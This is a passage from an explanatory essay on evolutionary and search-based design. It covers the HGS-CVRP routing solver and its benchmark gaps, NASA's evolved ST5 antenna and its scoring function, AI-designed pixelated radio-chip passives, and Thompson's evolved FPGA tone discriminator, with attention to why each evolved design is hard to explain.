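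Vidal's main addition in 2020 was SWAP\*, a move that exchanges two customers between routes and inserts each one wherever it fits best in its new route. An ordinary swap puts each customer in the other's old place. Checking every position for every pair would be slow, but Vidal proved that a customer's best new position is either the place the other customer has just left or one of the three best positions in that route before the exchange. Taking a customer out of a route removes only two of the old positions, the ones just before and just after that customer, so at least one of the best three remains. The program can therefore find the three best positions once and reuse them for many swaps. It also skips pairs of routes that lie in different directions from the depot.

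Vidal gives an example with 100 customers in which SWAP\* improved a plan that none of the standard moves could improve, by making an exchange between two routes. This exchange allowed a further improvement by moving a single customer, after which one quarter of the map matched the optimal plan.

### Overloaded vehicles and survival

The program also keeps plans that overload vehicles, but adds a penalty to their total length for each unit of excess load. In the small example, one vehicle could serve A, B and C on a route of length 14, and another could serve D on a route of length 6. The total length is 20, but the first vehicle carries 2 units too many. A penalty of 1 per unit raises the total to 22, which still beats the best legal plan, but a penalty of 2 per unit raises it to 24, which does not.

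Overloaded plans are useful because the best legal plans often fill vehicles almost completely. Moving one customer then overloads a vehicle until a second move relieves it, so a search that rejected every overload would never make the first move. The program adjusts the penalty for overloading so that about one local search in five ends with a legal plan. If a child is still overloaded, the program repeats the local search with 50% probability, using a penalty ten times as high.

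Local search makes plans more alike, because different starting points can lead to the same local optimum. On the royal road, loss of diversity left crossover with little to combine. HGS-CVRP guards against this by including diversity in the fitness function:

fitness = rank by cost + (1 − 4/N) × rank by diversity

Here N is the number of plans in the population, and a lower fitness is better. The diversity rank depends on how many pairs of neighbouring stops a plan doesn't share with the five plans most similar to it. In a population of 65, a plan that ranks 10th by cost and 50th by diversity has a fitness of about 57. A plan that ranks 30th by cost and 5th by diversity has a fitness of about 35, so it ranks better overall despite its higher cost. The factor in brackets gives cost slightly more weight than diversity, which guarantees that the four cheapest plans survive.

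The program keeps legal and overloaded plans in separate populations. When a population has grown from 25 plans to 65, the program removes 40, first duplicates and then the least fit.

### How close the plans come to the best known

Researchers compare routing programs by their gap, the percentage by which a program's plan is longer than the best-known solution. A gap of 0.11% on a plan of 1,000 kilometres means 1.1 extra kilometres.

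Vidal ran eight programs on the X set, allowing 4 minutes for 100 customers and 40 minutes for 1,000. HGS-CVRP had an average gap of 0.11%, about half the 2012 version's 0.21%. The best of the other programs averaged 0.19%. Google's OR-Tools, which Vidal notes is often used in practice, had a gap of 4.01% with its recommended settings, though it is a general toolkit and the others are specialised.

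Queiroga, Martinelli and colleagues, including Vidal, repeated the comparison with newer programs and larger problems in *The XL Instances and the CVRPLib Best Known Solution Challenge* (2026). One of the newer programs, AILS-II, repeatedly disturbs and repairs a single plan and has no population.

| Problems | Customers | Time limit | HGS-CVRP | AILS-II | OR-Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XML set | 100 | 1 minute | 0.003% | 0.009% | 1.45% |
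| X set, smaller half | 100 to about 330 | 10 minutes | 0.02% | 0.05% | 2.89% |
| X set, larger half | About 330 to 1,000 | 10 minutes | 0.28% | 0.11% | 5.01% |
| XL set | 1,000 to 10,000 | 2 hours | 1.36% | 0.07% | 6.81% |

The genetic algorithm is best on the smaller problems and falls well behind on the largest. Queiroga and colleagues think that maintaining many different plans works better at small sizes, while refining a single plan works better at large ones. The comparison on the XL set is somewhat unfair to HGS-CVRP, which, according to its documentation, is not meant for more than 1,000 customers. The researchers used the default settings and a single processor thread, and they say simple adjustments might have helped considerably.

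The gaps in the last row are also less certain than the others. All 10,000 XML problems have proven optimal solutions, so their gaps are exact. The best-known solutions for the XL set were the best plans found in the same experiment, and AILS-II found 93 of the 100.

The organisers of CVRPLib, the online library that hosts these problems, then invited others to improve on the XL solutions. In the 30 days from January 12, 2026, teams submitted 1,932 improvements. The largest reduction on any problem was 0.42%, and no team improved the solution to one of the problems. The true gaps are therefore somewhat larger than the table shows, but probably not by enough to change the ranking.

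### Neural networks and language models

Some newer solvers use a neural network trained on many example problems to build or improve a plan. Queiroga and colleagues say that researchers rarely tested these solvers on the standard collections. Many used simplified problems of their own, which made comparisons difficult.

*On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers* (2025) used the X-type benchmark. Neural solvers trained on problems similar to the test problems found shorter plans than hybrid genetic search within realistic time limits, but the classical methods were more robust to changes in the kind of problem. A company may have suitable training data for a district it serves every day but not for a new city it expands into.

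Time limits matter in such comparisons. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) gave hybrid genetic search a third of a second per customer. The search's gap was 0.29% on problems with fewer than 1,000 customers but 7.86% on six problems with more than 10,000. A neural solver that beats it on a very large problem has therefore not necessarily beaten the best classical method.

Researchers have used language models for route planning mainly to design parts for existing solvers. In *PyVRP+*, Malik, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used one to evolve heuristics for hybrid genetic search, and *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (2026) lists several similar projects. *Revisiting Learning to Delegate* (2026) tests heuristics found by language models against reference methods, including hybrid genetic search, on large problems. Hybrid genetic search failed to find any legal plan in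 12 of 1,080 runs.

Two of the top three teams in the CVRPLib challenge used heuristics that language models had helped to evolve. The winning team, from Huawei and City University of Hong Kong, held 51 of the 100 best solutions at the end. Its program built on AILS-II and also ran HGS-CVRP. But the team used about 117 years of processor time, so the result does not show how much the new heuristics contributed. A lone researcher used 239 processor hours, less than a four-thousandth of the winner's total, and finished with four best solutions. His program used AILS-II on the whole problem and HGS-CVRP on smaller pieces of it, which fits the pattern in the table.

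### PyVRP and commercial software

Real deliveries have more constraints than the test problems. For example, many customers accept goods only at certain times. PyVRP, a free package that Wouda and colleagues described in 2024, can handle these time windows. According to its own history, it grew out of a program from 2021, when a small team from the software company ORTEC added time windows to HGS-CVRP and won an international competition. PyVRP's gap on the X set was 0.22%, twice that of HGS-CVRP, but it could handle more kinds of problem. On problems with time windows and 1,000 customers, its gap was 0.40% after about two hours. Local search took 80–90% of the running time.

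PyVRP began as a genetic algorithm but no longer is one. Its current documentation describes a search that disturbs a single plan, improves it and decides whether to keep the result, much as AILS-II does. The developers, who have since founded a company called RoutingLab, report much better results in 2026 on problems with many thousands of customers. A company's use of PyVRP today is therefore not evidence that industry uses evolutionary algorithms.

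The same caution applies to OR-Tools, since the version in Vidal's comparison used guided local search. There is better evidence that companies develop evolutionary routing methods. ORTEC's competition program was evolutionary, and the quantum-technology company Terra Quantum came second in the CVRPLib challenge with an entry that included hybrid genetic search. Neither case shows that a delivery fleet follows the resulting plans, and a competition measures only part of what a fleet needs.

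### What a route plan leaves unexplained

A finished route plan has no hidden mechanism, so a dispatcher can read the stops, add up the loads and distances, and confirm that the plan is legal and costs what the program reports. But the search does not prove that the plan is the cheapest possible, or provide a reason for putting two customers on the same route.

Exact methods can supply the missing proof by finding a lower bound, a cost that no plan can beat. In the four-customer example, we can assign the customers values of 5 for A, 6 for B, 6 for C and 5.24 for D. Each of the ten possible routes costs at least as much as the sum of its customers' values. For example, AB costs 12 and its values add up to 11, while BC costs 12 and its values add up to 12. Since every plan visits each customer once, every plan must cost at least 5 + 6 + 6 + 5.24 = 22.24. The plan DA and BC costs exactly that,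 so it is optimal.

Prices like these are part of branch-cut-and-price, the method used in the proofs for the X set. A real problem has too many routes to check one by one, so the program searches for a route that is shorter than the sum of its customers' prices, and adjusts the prices whenever it finds one. Even the best prices often add up to less than the length of the shortest plan. The program then adds constraints or divides the problem into cases, and finds a bound for each. An unfinished proof still limits how much a better plan could save. If the bound is 980 kilometres and the best plan found is 1,000, no other plan can save more than 20 kilometres.

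The genetic algorithm can help with the proof by supplying a good plan. An exact solver can then discard any case whose lower bound is at least as high as that plan's cost. According to CVRPLib's *XML100 Instances for the Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem*, the exact methods that solved the XML problems started from very good solutions found by HGS-CVRP.

The evidence is weaker where no proof exists. For the 39 unproven problems in the X set, Queiroga and colleagues report a widespread belief that most of the best-known solutions are optimal. Several strong programs have run for a long time, and nobody has improved any of the solutions since June 2021. Current exact methods cannot handle the XL set at all, and the best plans found for it in 120 processor hours per problem could be improved in 99 of 100 cases.

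A proof of optimality gives only part of the design rationale. In the small example, a reader can infer a reason for the plan from the prices: separate trips to B and C would cost 18, and one trip to both costs 12. But for hundreds of customers, the proof may contain hundreds of prices and a long list of cases, and reading it would do little to explain why the van goes to one street before another.

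A dispatcher can get a more useful answer by asking how much the alternative would add to the total. In the example, putting A and B on the same route raises the best total from 22.24 to 26. This test is less reliable on a large problem, because the program may not find the best plan with or without the change. In the 2026 comparison, 50 runs of HGS-CVRP on the largest X problem produced plans averaging 73,040 in length, while the best was 72,688. An apparent increase of 0.2% from a dispatcher's change could therefore be due to chance in the search.

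Some details of a plan are arbitrary. When distances are the same in both directions, a van can drive any route backwards without adding distance, so the order B-C is as good as C-B. The plan still has to list the stops in some order, and a driver may assume that the order matters. The driver may also know something that the score leaves out, such as that C's loading bay is busy in the morning. A driver who can't tell which parts of the plan save distance may keep an arbitrary order that reaches C when the bay is busy, or change a part that was keeping the route short. If the planner tells drivers which routes are reversible, they can reverse those routes without making them longer. Adding the loading bay's hours to the problem as a time window would let the search take them into account.

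## The antenna evolved for NASA's Space Technology 5 satellites

The antenna that NASA sent into orbit on three small satellites in 2006 is a wire with several bends, and its design is hard to interpret. An evolutionary algorithm, not an engineer, determined where the bends went by simulating candidate antennas and scoring them against the mission's radio requirements.

The Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission tested new spacecraft technology and measured how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetosphere. Each satellite was about 53 cm across, with one antenna on top and another underneath.

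### What the antenna had to do

*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) lists the main requirements for the first planned orbit, about 35,000 km above the Earth.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Transmit frequency | 8,470 MHz |
| Receive frequency | 7,209.125 MHz |
| Standing-wave ratio | Below 1.2 when transmitting, below 1.5 when receiving |
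| Gain | At least 0 dBic at every angle from 40° to 80° off the antenna's axis, all the way round |
| Mass | Under 165 g |
| Size | Under 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm across |

The standing-wave ratio shows how much of the signal bounces back from the antenna into its cable. A ratio of 1 means no reflection, while the antenna reflects about 0.8% of the power at 1.2 and 4% at 1.5. Gain compares the signal in one direction with that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. At 0 dBic the two signals are equally strong, at 3 dBic the real antenna's signal is twice as strong, and at −5 dBic about a third as strong. The "c" stands for circular polarisation, in which the wave's electric field rotates as it travels.

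Each requirement was ordinary on its own, but few antennas cover such a wide range of directions with circular polarisation and also reflect little at two well-separated frequencies. The contract went to the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, whose engineers designed a quadrifilar helix, made of four wires wound around a common axis. Jason Lohn's group at NASA's Ames Research Center independently evolved its antenna at the same time.

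### An antenna written as a program

Based on past experience with wire antennas, the group decided in advance that the antenna would have four identical arms, each rotated 90° from the next. The search therefore needed to evolve only one arm.

The group ran two algorithms. The first was a form of genetic programming, in which the genotype was a small program modelled on LOGO, a language whose commands steer a "turtle" that draws a line behind it. The command "forward" adds a straight wire of a given length and radius. Three "rotate" commands, one for each axis in space, change the direction of the next wire. Construction starts at the top of a vertical feed wire 0.4 cm long. For example, a program can make an arm with a bend in the middle by turning 60° away from the vertical, adding 1 cm of wire, turning again and adding another centimetre. The commands form a tree, and the arm forks wherever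 the tree does.

The second algorithm allowed no forks and stored the coordinates of each joint, so it needed 12 numbers to describe an arm with four segments. It had a population of 50, compared with 200 for the first.

The group simulated every candidate antenna with a program called NEC4. It divides the wires into short pieces, calculates the current in each piece and adds up the radio waves these currents produce. The satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths wide, which made it slow to simulate, so the group replaced it with an infinite flat sheet of metal during the search. They then checked good designs on a sheet with the size and shape of the satellite's top. The first design took about 10 hours of computing, according to SpaceNews.

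### The score and the allowance for bad soldering

For the branching arms, the fitness function was a product of three numbers, and the search tried to make it as small as possible:

F = vswr × gain × outlier

The first factor is the product of the standing-wave ratios at the transmit and receive frequencies. If the transmit ratio exceeds 1.15, the program adds twice the excess as a penalty, and it does the same for a receive ratio above 1.25. A ratio below 1.1 counts as 1.1, so there is no reward for going lower.

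For the other two factors, the program samples the gain every 5° from 40° to 90° off the axis and every 5° around it, which makes 792 directions. The gain factor is 1 plus a tenth of the total shortfall below 0.5 dBic. This threshold is half a decibel above the required 0 dBic to allow for errors in the simulation. The outlier factor is 1 plus 0.1 for every direction with a gain below 0.01 dBic.

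Suppose a candidate has a receive ratio of 1.3 and a transmit ratio of 1.2. With the penalties these become 1.4 and 1.3, and their product is 1.82. Ten directions have a gain of 0.3 dBic, five have −0.5 dBic and the rest meet the target. The total shortfall is 10 × 0.2 + 5 × 1 = 7, so the gain factor is 1.7. The outlier factor is 1.5, and

F = 1.82 × 1.7 × 1.5 ≈ 4.64

If a mutation raises the five weak directions to 0.3 dBic, the gain factor falls to 1.3, the outlier factor to 1 and F to about 2.37. The lowest possible score is 1.21.

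A person had to bend and solder the winning antenna, so it would never match the drawing exactly. The program therefore scored each candidate several times with small random changes to the joint angles and wire radii, and kept the worst score. Lower scores were better, so a design that scored 2.0 as drawn but 6.0 with a joint slightly off would rank below one that scored 2.5 as drawn and never worse than 2.8. Lohn and colleagues found that antennas evolved with these random changes also tended to work well over a wider range of frequencies.

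The best antenna from the branching algorithm, ST5-3-10, met the specification. The group built and tested it at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in a room whose walls absorb radio waves. The measured standing-wave ratios were slightly above the limits. Lohn and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that correcting it would bring the ratios within the limits. Their description of the antenna as fully compliant therefore relied partly on that prediction.

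### A new orbit and a new antenna

While ST5-3-10 was going through its flight tests, a change of launch vehicle meant the satellites would fly in a much lower orbit. The antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic within 40° of its axis. Linden, Hornby and colleagues explain that no antenna with four identical arms could do this, because its symmetry leaves a null, a direction with no signal, along the axis. Only the sideways part of a current sends waves in that direction. Each arm carries the same current as its neighbour, turned by 90°, so the sideways parts in opposite arms cancel, however the search bends the arms.

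The group therefore switched to a single arm. They also ruled out forks, which had been difficult to build precisely, and changed the score. Each satellite would spin about 40 times a minute, so a gain that varied around the axis would make the signal fluctuate. They replaced the outlier factor with a smoothness factor based on how much the gain varied at each angle. The new gain factor had separate targets and weights for different angles, and each decibel of shortfall below the minimum counted three times. At 60° off the axis, for example, the target was 2 dBic and the minimum 0 dBic. Before weighting, a gain of 1 dBic gave a penalty of 1, and a gain of −1 dBic gave a penalty of 5.

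Within a month of the change, the group had designed and prototyped a new antenna, ST5-33-142-7. It passed its tests, and three copies became the first evolved hardware in space when they launched on March 22, 2006. Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008) report in *Human-competitive evolved antennas* that the antennas flew until June 30.

### How it compared with the contractor's antenna

Linden and colleagues measured pairs of antennas on a mock-up of the satellite. Two of the contractor's helical antennas achieved 38% efficiency, one helical and one evolved antenna 80%, and two evolved antennas 93%. The satellites flew with one antenna of each type. The evolved design also needed no phasing circuit, and it took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helical one.

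These figures favour the evolved antenna, but the contractor's engineers had aimed for a "desired" pattern that NASA issued in addition to the requirements in the table, with 2 dBic at 80° off the axis and 4 dBic at 90°. Their antenna missed part of the required pattern, and the mission managers accepted it. In a 2004 award entry, Lohn, Hornby and Linden wrote correctly that the contractor's antenna had not met the requirements and theirs had, but they left out the managers' decision. The group wrote in a 2008 paper that the first evolved antennas were "comparable in performance" to the helix, while Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, state that both outperformed it.

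It is also unclear how much of the success was due to evolution. The group wanted an antenna that would fly, so they did not compare their two algorithms with each other or with any other search method, and they did not repeat runs to collect statistics. A simple hill climber, like the one that beat the genetic algorithm on the royal road, might have done well here too. The simulator, the choice of a bent wire and the worst-case scoring would have helped any search method.

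### What nobody could explain about the shape

Lohn and colleagues called ST5-3-10 "organic-looking" and thought that expert designers would probably not have produced it, but its mechanism was known. NEC4 computes the current in every piece of wire from standard physics, and the tests agreed well enough with the simulator's predictions. An antenna evolved in a simulator can use only the physics in that simulator, whereas a circuit evolved on real hardware can exploit effects that nobody modelled.

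The engineers could explain the features they had chosen themselves. The final antenna had one arm because the signals from four would cancel overhead, and it had no forks because forks were hard to build. But they had no design rationale for the angle of a particular bend, and could say only that the whole wire had scored well with the bend in it.

The genotype of ST5-3-10 was no easier to follow. Two rotations are enough to point a wire in any direction, but the evolved program contained runs of up to a dozen. This resembles the bloat in evolved formulas, since the extra commands did not worsen the score.

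An engineer could still learn something about the bends by changing them one at a time in the simulator and scoring the antenna again. The worst-case scoring was already a rough version of this test. The winner kept a good score when all its joints were slightly wrong, so the exact angles cannot have mattered much, at least within the range of errors the program tried.

When the orbit changed, the group could not tell from the bends of ST5-3-10 how to modify it, so they ran the search again, which took less than a month. They first had to understand why four arms would fail, because a search restricted to four arms would never have found a working design. Understanding the antenna's general form was therefore useful, even though nobody could explain its details.

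The encoding can also make an evolved antenna look familiar. For a NASA communications satellite, TDRS-C, the same group evolved a crossed-element Yagi antenna, which is a row of metal crosses along an axis. The genotype was a list of numbers that set the antenna's height and the crosses' size and spacing. The specification called for one kind of element for receiving and another for both receiving and transmitting, and the search found a single design that could serve as both. Engineers already knew why such a row sends a beam forwards, so only the exact measurements had no stated reason.

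### Keeping several goals apart

The product F combines all the goals into one number, so the designer has to decide in advance how to trade one goal against another. The alternative is to keep the goals separate. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Along the front, a designer can do better on one goal only by doing worse on another.

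NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that Kalyanmoy Deb and three colleagues published in 2002, searches for the whole front at once. Suppose three parents and three children have the following errors.

| Candidate | Reflection | Gain shortfall | Product | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| D | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| E | 3 | 7 | 21 | 2 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 30 | 2 |

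The first step is non-dominated sorting. B dominates E, and C dominates F, but nothing dominates A, B, C or D, so these four make up the first front. The program sets them aside and repeats the test on the remaining candidates, which puts E and F in the second front.

The program then fills the next generation front by front. Here it has three places, and the first front has four members. To choose among them, it computes each candidate's crowding distance, which measures how far apart its neighbours on the front are. For each goal, it takes the gap between the two neighbours, divides it by the full range, and adds up the results. Both goals here range from 1 to 9, so the range is 8:

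B: (4 − 1)/8 + (9 − 4)/8 = 1

C: (9 − 2)/8 + (6 − 1)/8 = 1.5

A and D are at the ends of the front and survive automatically. C has more room around it than B, so the next generation is A, C and D.

A search that ranked the candidates by the product would keep A, D and B. It would discard C, the most balanced of the four, because in a product a very low value on one goal can offset a high value on another. The ST5 score limited this effect by giving no credit for reducing the standing-wave ratio below 1.1 or raising the gain above 0.5 dBic. The antenna also had fixed requirements, which made a single score reasonable. NSGA-II is more useful when people have not yet decided how to balance the goals. DesignBuilder, a program that simulates the energy use of buildings, uses a method based on NSGA-II to show architects how much extra construction cost a given cut in carbon emissions would require.

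An engineer can use the Pareto front to justify choosing one finished antenna over another, but not to explain the bends in any of them. An engineer who picks C, for example, can point out that B has less reflection but a larger gain shortfall. Pareto ranking also works poorly with many goals, because almost any candidate then beats any other on at least one goal. If each of the 792 directions were a separate goal, few antennas would dominate another.

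### Wireless chips that look like QR codes

Engineers now use the same kind of search to design parts of radio chips. Besides transistors, these chips contain passive structures, which are metal patterns that filter, combine or redirect signals. Engineers traditionally choose a known pattern and adjust its dimensions. A group led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University instead divides the area into a grid of tiles and uses an algorithm to choose which tiles to fill with metal. The group and researchers in India described a general version of this method in *Nature Communications* in December 2024.

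A 12 × 12 grid has about 2 × 10^43 possible layouts, and simulating each candidate accurately would make the search very slow. In *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, Karahan, Shao and Sengupta avoid this by training a neural network on about 300,000 fast simulations and 128,000 accurate ones to predict a layout's behaviour at 81 frequencies. A genetic algorithm then searched with the network in place of the simulator. It scored about 4,000 layouts in less than a second and finished 100 generations in about two minutes. Such a run scores about 400,000 layouts, roughly the number of simulations used for training, so the network saves the most time when the group reuses it for other designs.

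Crossover suits the grid well. Slides from ASP-DAC, a chip-design conference, describe the version used in an earlier Princeton paper. The program takes the two best layouts, cuts both along a random line, joins the pieces into new layouts and flips some tiles at random.

That earlier paper, *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), reports measurements on an amplifier with a tiled output network, which delivered about 47 to 89 milliwatts from 30 to 94 GHz with an efficiency of 16% to 24.7%. Other groups have since built similar devices. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) combines a neural network with a genetic algorithm, and its amplifier reached a peak efficiency of 51% to 63% at much lower frequencies, 1.9 to 2.5 GHz. In August 2026, the University of Waterloo's *Automated design framework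 delivers a GaN power amplifier* (2026) announced a 10-watt amplifier with matching networks whose layout and component values had both evolved.

Sengupta said of the 2024 designs, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better" (quoted in Sullivan, 2025, *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*). He also said that the system sometimes produces faulty arrangements, which human designers have to correct. This is a likely risk when a network replaces the simulator, because a search for high scores will also find layouts that the network wrongly rates as good. A full simulation before manufacture can catch these errors.

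In August 2025, Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* announced a grant of nearly $10 million for a larger project led by Sengupta. The team planned to use reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and reward, and diffusion models, which build a design by gradually removing noise.

One of the partners is the University of Southern California, where Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi design structures with several layers of metal. In *Algorithmic Design and Optimization of On-Chip Multilayered Pixelated Passive Networks*, they calculate that three metal layers and the connections between them allow 13 arrangements at each position, compared with two for a single layer. A 10 × 10 grid then has about 10^111 layouts instead of 10^30, and each takes 10 to 20 times as long to simulate, so they could not produce enough examples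 to train a neural network. Instead, they use the full simulator with a simpler search, which makes 4 to 12 copies of the best layout so far, flips up to ten tiles in each and keeps the best result. This is close to the one-parent search that solved OneMax. As with ST5, the simulations took too long to compare many algorithms.

In *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026), Chenna said the team had no explanation for why the geometries work. Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for almost 30 years, said he could not explain why the computer's designs were better than his own. Explaining this is harder than explaining how one layout works, because it requires a comparison with all the designs he might have drawn. There may be no detailed explanation. Chenna and Hashemi's repeated searches produced several different layouts with almost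 identical performance, so much of any one pattern is probably arbitrary.

The mechanism of a single layout seems easier to work out. Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, note that how these structures work "has received little study", which suggests that they were poorly understood partly because few people had tried to understand them. They gave layouts to the language model Claude Opus 5.5 as grids of text characters, with no calculator or simulator, and asked it to describe each one as a circuit of ordinary components. It traced the connections correctly in all 22 layouts. In one evolved layout, it found a chain of components that lowers the impedance, followed by an inductor to ground. It also identified tiles with no connection to the signal path, which it judged to have no effect. These tiles resemble the hitchhiking zeros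 on the royal road.

The model's numerical predictions were less reliable. Its average error on eight evolved layouts was 0.30 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible), compared with 0.76 for a fixed guess. It predicted features at frequencies about 16% too low, and it misjudged the intended frequency of all five layouts designed for 40 GHz. Most of the error came from the circuits it had inferred rather than its arithmetic, so its explanations were approximate.

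The diagnoses were still good enough to help with repairs. Zhou and Sengupta gave the model seven evolved layouts that had failed their specifications. For each layout, it could run five simulations and change at most twelve tiles. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. The simulator's feedback also helped, so the repairs do not prove that every diagnosis was right.

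## The evolved circuit whose timing mechanism was never fully explained

The ST5 antenna and the Princeton chip layouts were designed in simulators, so engineers knew which physical laws were at work in them. In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran a genetic algorithm that scored every candidate circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulator. It produced a small circuit that distinguishes between two tones. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later worked out most of how the circuit operates, but they never identified the physical effect it uses to measure time.

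### The chip and the task

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). An FPGA contains a grid of small identical cells, and a memory on the chip determines what each cell does and where it gets its inputs. Writing new bits into this memory turns the chip into a different circuit, whereas an ordinary chip's circuit is fixed at the factory.

Thompson used the Xilinx XC6216, which has 64 × 64 cells. Each cell can compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND, or act as a multiplexer, a switch that uses one input to choose between two others. Each cell exchanges signals with its four neighbours and can pass a signal straight across itself. No setting of the memory can damage this chip, so the algorithm could safely try any string of bits.

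In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson's task was to distinguish two square waves, which are signals that jump back and forth between a high and a low voltage. The circuit receives a wave at one pin and should output a steady 5 volts if the wave repeats 10,000 times a second (10 kHz) and a steady 0 volts if it repeats 1,000 times a second (1 kHz), or the other way round. An engineer would normally time the wave against a clock signal or the charging of a capacitor through a resistor. Thompson provided no clock and no parts outside the chip, and he confined the circuit to a 10 × 10-cell corner of it.

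That makes the task hard because the cells are so fast. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so even a chain of all 100 cells would delay it by less than half a microsecond, whereas the 10 kHz wave stays high for 50 microseconds at a time and the 1 kHz wave for 500. Many people believed, and may have told Thompson's group, that it could not be done.

### Scoring circuits on the chip

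Each cell needed 18 bits, so the genotype was a string of 1,800 bits. Thompson started with 50 random strings. In each generation the program copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49, choosing parents by rank so that the best string would have, on average, twice as many offspring as the middle one. It used one-point crossover with a probability of 0.7 and flipped each bit with a probability of 0.0015, which gave an average of about 2.7 flips per string.

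To score a string, the program loaded it into the chip and played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. An integrator, which adds up a voltage over time, took one reading per tone. The score was proportional to

|k₁ × (sum of readings at 1 kHz) − k₂ × (sum of readings at 10 kHz)|

Because of the absolute value, either tone may produce the high output. The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1%, but the search failed when Thompson set both to 1. Circuits that merely copy their input to their output give slightly different readings for the two tones, so they received a positive score and became a local optimum that the search could not leave. He therefore chose constants that gave such circuits a score of zero.

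An earlier scoring rule had failed for another reason. It depended only on whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 0 from a logical 1. A circuit whose average output shifted by a tenth of a volt between the tones would usually score no better than one whose output did not shift at all. Selection could not then favour the circuit with the shift, just as it could not favour an incomplete block on the royal road, which scored nothing.

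The ten tones take 5 seconds, which explains the length of the experiment:

50 circuits × 5 seconds = 250 seconds per generation

250 seconds × 5,000 generations = 1,250,000 seconds, or about 14.5 days

The run took two to three weeks, including some extra time for saving data. It tested about 250,000 circuits out of roughly 10^542 possible strings.

### How the circuit improved

Thompson kept an oscilloscope attached to the output pin, so he could watch what the best circuit did at each stage.

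| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input, with a very fast ripple |
| 650 | Mostly high at 1 kHz, still a copy of the input at 10 kHz |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 volts at 1 kHz, little change at 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high at 1 kHz and mostly low at 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low at 1 kHz, high at 10 kHz except for rapid glitches |
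| 3,500 | Correct except for rare spikes |
| 4,100 | No visible errors |

The neat response at generation 1,100 had disappeared by generation 1,400, but this could still have been progress under the scoring rule, which rewarded a larger difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. A copy of a square wave averages about 2.5 volts, so the earlier circuit's averages differed by about 2.5 volts. Averages of 4.5 and 1 volts would differ by 3.5 volts and score better, even if the waveforms were untidy.

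Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". A logic gate is an amplifier made of a few transistors. It amplifies so strongly that its output is nearly always fully high or fully low, and designers follow rules that keep it that way. They allow feedback loops to act only at set moments, often the ticks of a clock. The score did not enforce these rules, so the evolved circuit could use the cells as amplifiers, with voltages between high and low.

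The population's strings also became nearly alike before the scores began to rise. Thompson had expected this, although it looks like a bad sign after the royal road experiments. He, Harvey and Husbands had argued in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* that evolving hardware often means moving one "species" of similar genotypes through the search space, mainly by mutation. Many mutations leave the score unchanged, and a population that tolerates them can drift a long way until an improvement comes within reach. The hill climber that solved R1 benefited from the same kind of drift. Thompson's paper reports no run without crossover, so it is unclear whether crossover contributed much.

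### Which cells mattered

To analyse the final circuit, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output pin. Only about half of the cells and wires had a path to it.

Thompson then wrote a program to find which cells the circuit didn't need. It picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If performance fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and picked another. Some cells in the top-left corner individually had too small an effect for the test to detect, but clamping them all together noticeably harmed performance. For these, he set the clamps by hand and watched the oscilloscope for several minutes each time.

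Some of the 32 remaining cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson clamped them. Clamping those in the top-left corner caused only a few unwanted pulses or a short delay before the output changed. Clamping one cell at the bottom right disrupted the circuit severely, although no other cell used the result it computed. Thompson could tell from clamping that a cell mattered, but not what it did. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

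### Temperature and other chips

During evolution the chip's temperature stayed within 5 degrees of about 31 °C. At 31.2 °C, the finished circuit gave a steady high output for all the frequencies Thompson tried above 4.5 kHz and a steady low output for those below 1.6 kHz. In between, the output switched rapidly between high and low. He then heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. The changeover moved to higher frequencies when the chip was hotter and to lower ones when it was colder. At both extremes the circuit still gave the right output most of the time, but it made brief errors on one of the two tones.

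Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region. After 100 more generations, the population had fully recovered.

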